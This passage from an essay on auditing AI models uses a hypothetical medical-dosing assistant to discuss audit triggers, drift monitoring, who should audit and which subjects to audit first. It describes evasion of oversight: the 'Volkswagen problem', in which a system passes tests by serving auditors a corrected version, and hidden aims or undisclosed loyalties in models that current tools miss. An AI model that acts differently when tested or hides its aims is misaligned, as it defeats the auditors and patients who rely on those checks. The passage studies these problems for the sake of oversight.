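The new model favored elite founders mainly by funding them much more often than the others, and the overall gap more than doubled. An auditor who had measured only the sums that funded founders received would have reported that the gap had shrunk by more than two-thirds. The tests were a year apart, so other changes in that year may also have affected the results, but they are still a good reason to measure a preference in more than one way.

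The health company may not know when its supplier changes the model. Facchini read the published policies of six companies that provide or host models and found that they promised between no notice and six months. In the two cases where the promise could be checked against what happened, OpenAI and Mistral had promised six months and gave three. None of the contracts guaranteed that a model would stay the same. In October 2026 Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and announced this in a changelog but not in the model's replies.

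Facchini wants providers to identify the exact model version in every response and model changes to trigger new audits. Guha and colleagues warn against an audit after every update, because companies constantly make small adjustments and might delay useful ones to avoid the expense. If the health company had to wait for an auditor before correcting the limit of 2,000 mg, patients would keep receiving the wrong limit. The company should be free to fix a dangerous error at once and have the fix audited afterwards.

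A workable rule would match the amount of new testing to the event:

| Event | What the auditor repeats |
|---|---|
| The supplier replaces, retrains or redirects the model | The whole audit |
| The company changes the assistant's instructions, filters, tools or sources | The tasks affected, and a random sample of the others |
| The company offers the assistant for a new use, language or group of patients | New claims and tasks for that group or use |
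| A drug label changes | Every claim about that drug |
| A patient is seriously harmed, or someone makes a credible complaint | The claim involved and similar claims about other drugs |
| A year passes without any of these | The whole audit |

Brundage and colleagues likewise want each finding to list its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true, which works only if someone notices the change. In Facchini's test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 favoured elite founders more strongly in October 2026 than it had five weeks earlier, although the version named in its responses was the same. Facchini repeated the test only once, so this may have been ordinary variation.

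The company can watch for such shifts by running 100 varied tasks every night. Suppose the assistant normally fails 1% of them and the company sets an alarm for four or more failures. The alarm will go off by mistake about once every eight weeks. If the true failure rate rises to 5%, the alarm has a 74% chance of going off on the first night and a 93% chance of going off within two. Setting the alarm for a single failure would catch the change sooner, but it would then go off on most nights when nothing had changed.

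### Who should do the auditing

Guha and colleagues judge proposals for AI regulation by whether they are technically and institutionally feasible. A proposal is technically feasible if there are methods that experts accept and companies can follow. It is institutionally feasible if someone has the staff, powers and independence to enforce it. The audit of doses does fairly well technically, since every step uses a method researchers have already tried in some form, but finding the right people to carry it out is harder.

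Government inspectors aren't paid by the company they audit, and the law can empower them to demand access. But there are few of them. Guha and colleagues note that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs take government jobs, and they consider it unrealistic to expect an agency such as the Federal Trade Commission to audit large numbers of AI systems.

This objection is weaker for narrow subjects. The audit of 200 claims involves 2,400 tasks. If two pharmacists each spend two minutes on every reply, the marking takes 160 hours in total, or about two weeks of full-time work each. A medicines regulator already employs people who can do this, and would need only a few engineers to run the tests. It could not do the same for every subject a general-purpose model discusses.

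The number of private auditors could grow faster, but a company that chooses and pays its auditor has influence over the result. Guha and colleagues cite randomised trials in which environmental auditors reported more truthfully when they were paid from public funds rather than by the firms they inspected. They also report that HireVue, another maker of hiring software, announced that its product had passed a civil rights audit after apparently limiting what the auditors could examine. Anyone who wanted to read the audit had to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

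In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose a system partway between public inspection and private auditing. The government would decide what results it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to hire one of these regulators, which could set rules, run tests and impose fines. Regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, and companies could switch between them. A regulator whose clients did badly on the government's own checks could lose its licence.

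Under this system, a government might require that fewer than one in 10,000 of the health assistant's replies recommend a dangerous dose. One licensed regulator might test the assistant every night, and another might build software to check each dose before the patient sees it. Hadfield and Clark think competition would attract money and engineers that governments cannot. They also expect regulators to work across borders, so a single firm could test the assistant against the drug labels of several countries.

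However, a company choosing its regulator may prefer a lenient one, and only a credible threat to withdraw regulators' licences would prevent this. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would need enough expertise to evaluate the regulators, and enough regulators in each field to give companies a real choice. Their system therefore works best where the government can measure the result. A government could compare two regulators by counting dangerous doses, but it would struggle to tell which was better at finding hidden aims. Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies that such regulators would oversee.

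Brundage and colleagues focus on the companies that build the most advanced models. Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser, now runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes independent audits. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that Brundage compares AI models with vacuum cleaners, whose batteries independent laboratories test for fire risk. No one forces AI companies to test their models to any comparable standard.

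AVERI's proposal has four levels of assurance. An audit at Level 1 takes a few weeks and relies heavily on what the company says. The auditors can query several versions of a model, read its written reasoning and switch its filters on and off. Level 2 takes months and adds internal documents, samples of logs and interviews with staff. At Level 3 the auditors stay for years, with full access to the models and the authority to examine anything that worries them. Level 4 is designed for cases where the company may be actively deceiving the auditors, and includes unannounced inspections and tamper-evident records of computer use. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only Level 1 achievable immediately. They hoped Level 2 would be ready by the middle of the year, and that Levels 3 and 4 would follow during 2027 with enough investment.

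Apart from the probe, the audit of doses could run almost entirely on Level 1 access. But at that level the auditor would be unlikely to detect deliberate fraud. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) call this the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel cars ran more cleanly when their software detected an emissions test. The health company could give the auditor a corrected assistant and give patients the old one. The auditor can make this much harder by opening several ordinary accounts without telling the company and checking that the answers match those from the assistant she was given.

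These audits do not have to expose trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. The company's directors, and sometimes the regulator, would receive the full report, and the public would receive a shorter one. For the health assistant, the public version should at least name the claims tested, the standard, the date, the version of the model and the number of failures. It can leave out the model's weights, which patients don't need. The regulator should also keep some test questions secret so that nobody can train a model on them.

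This evidence favours a mixed system for narrow products. The regulator would set the claims and the thresholds, choose an auditor from a licensed list, and pay the fee from a levy on the industry. It would also repeat a sample of the audits itself. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does something similar in American accounting, where it registers the firms that audit listed companies and inspects their work. Guha and colleagues cite evidence that these inspections have improved audits, although the board expected to find deficiencies in 40% of the audits it reviewed in 2022, twenty years after Congress created it.

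Small companies would struggle most with the cost. A two-person start-up could not pay for 2,400 tasks every time its supplier released a new model, but it could use a bank of questions that the regulator maintains for everyone. The supplier could also pay for the tests that concern the model itself, leaving the start-up responsible only for what it added. Insurers may require audits where the law does not. The Decoder reports that Brundage expects some to demand an independent evaluation before they cover businesses that rely heavily on AI.

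### Which subjects to start with

Settled facts in a narrow field are the easiest subject to audit. There is an official answer, the people who know it already work for regulators and hospitals, and the company can repeat any test it disputes. Hadfield and Clark mention the steam boilers that used to explode on American riverboats. A private institute of engineers published safety standards for them in 1836, and democratic oversight seemed unnecessary because everybody wanted safe boilers. Similarly, everybody wants the correct dose of paracetamol. Tax deadlines, building codes and the rules of the road would also be good candidates for an audit.

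An audit of honesty under pressure needs more judgement, because someone has to decide which pressures are realistic and whether leaving out a fact counts as lying. But the auditor does not need an outside authority on every subject, since she compares the model's answers with one another. Few people would defend a model that lies to customers. Until automatic marking improves, a regulator could publish how often models lie without setting a limit.

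It is harder to audit whether a model follows its developer's own specification, although the developer can hardly object to the standard. The auditor has to turn a sentence such as "be helpful but not reckless" into several hundred situations with marked answers, and pharmacists, lawyers and engineers may all read that sentence differently. A general profile of the model's values cannot replace these situations. Chetvergov and colleagues did not have enough usable evidence to support a single profile of any model across its ratings, choices and free answers. The auditor would do better to test specific promises, such as that the model will tell users when it is unsure.

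Undisclosed loyalties may be the most important thing for an auditor to find, and people of every political outlook would want to know about them. They rank low because the auditor cannot tell when she has looked hard enough. Current tools miss many of the aims that researchers plant in models, and the search needs access that AVERI reserves for its upper levels. If she already suspects a particular loyalty, such as a preference for one brand of painkiller, testing for it is almost as easy as the test for doses. A regulator could therefore require tests for a published list of likely loyalties, including those to the developer's own products, its investors and the government of its home country, without claiming that models that pass have no undisclosed loyalties.

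Contested political values come last, although they are not the hardest to measure. An auditor can count how often a model writes a better essay for one side than for the other, but there is no agreed standard for what the count should be. Hadfield and Clark argue that choices about values belong to governments that answer to voters, not to committees of engineers. Their argument is good for discrimination in hiring, where legislatures have passed laws and courts have spent decades interpreting them, but poor for political opinion, because the officials who would set the standard have an interest in what models say about them. At most, a regulator should require developers here to run such comparisons, publish the questions and results, and leave readers to judge them.
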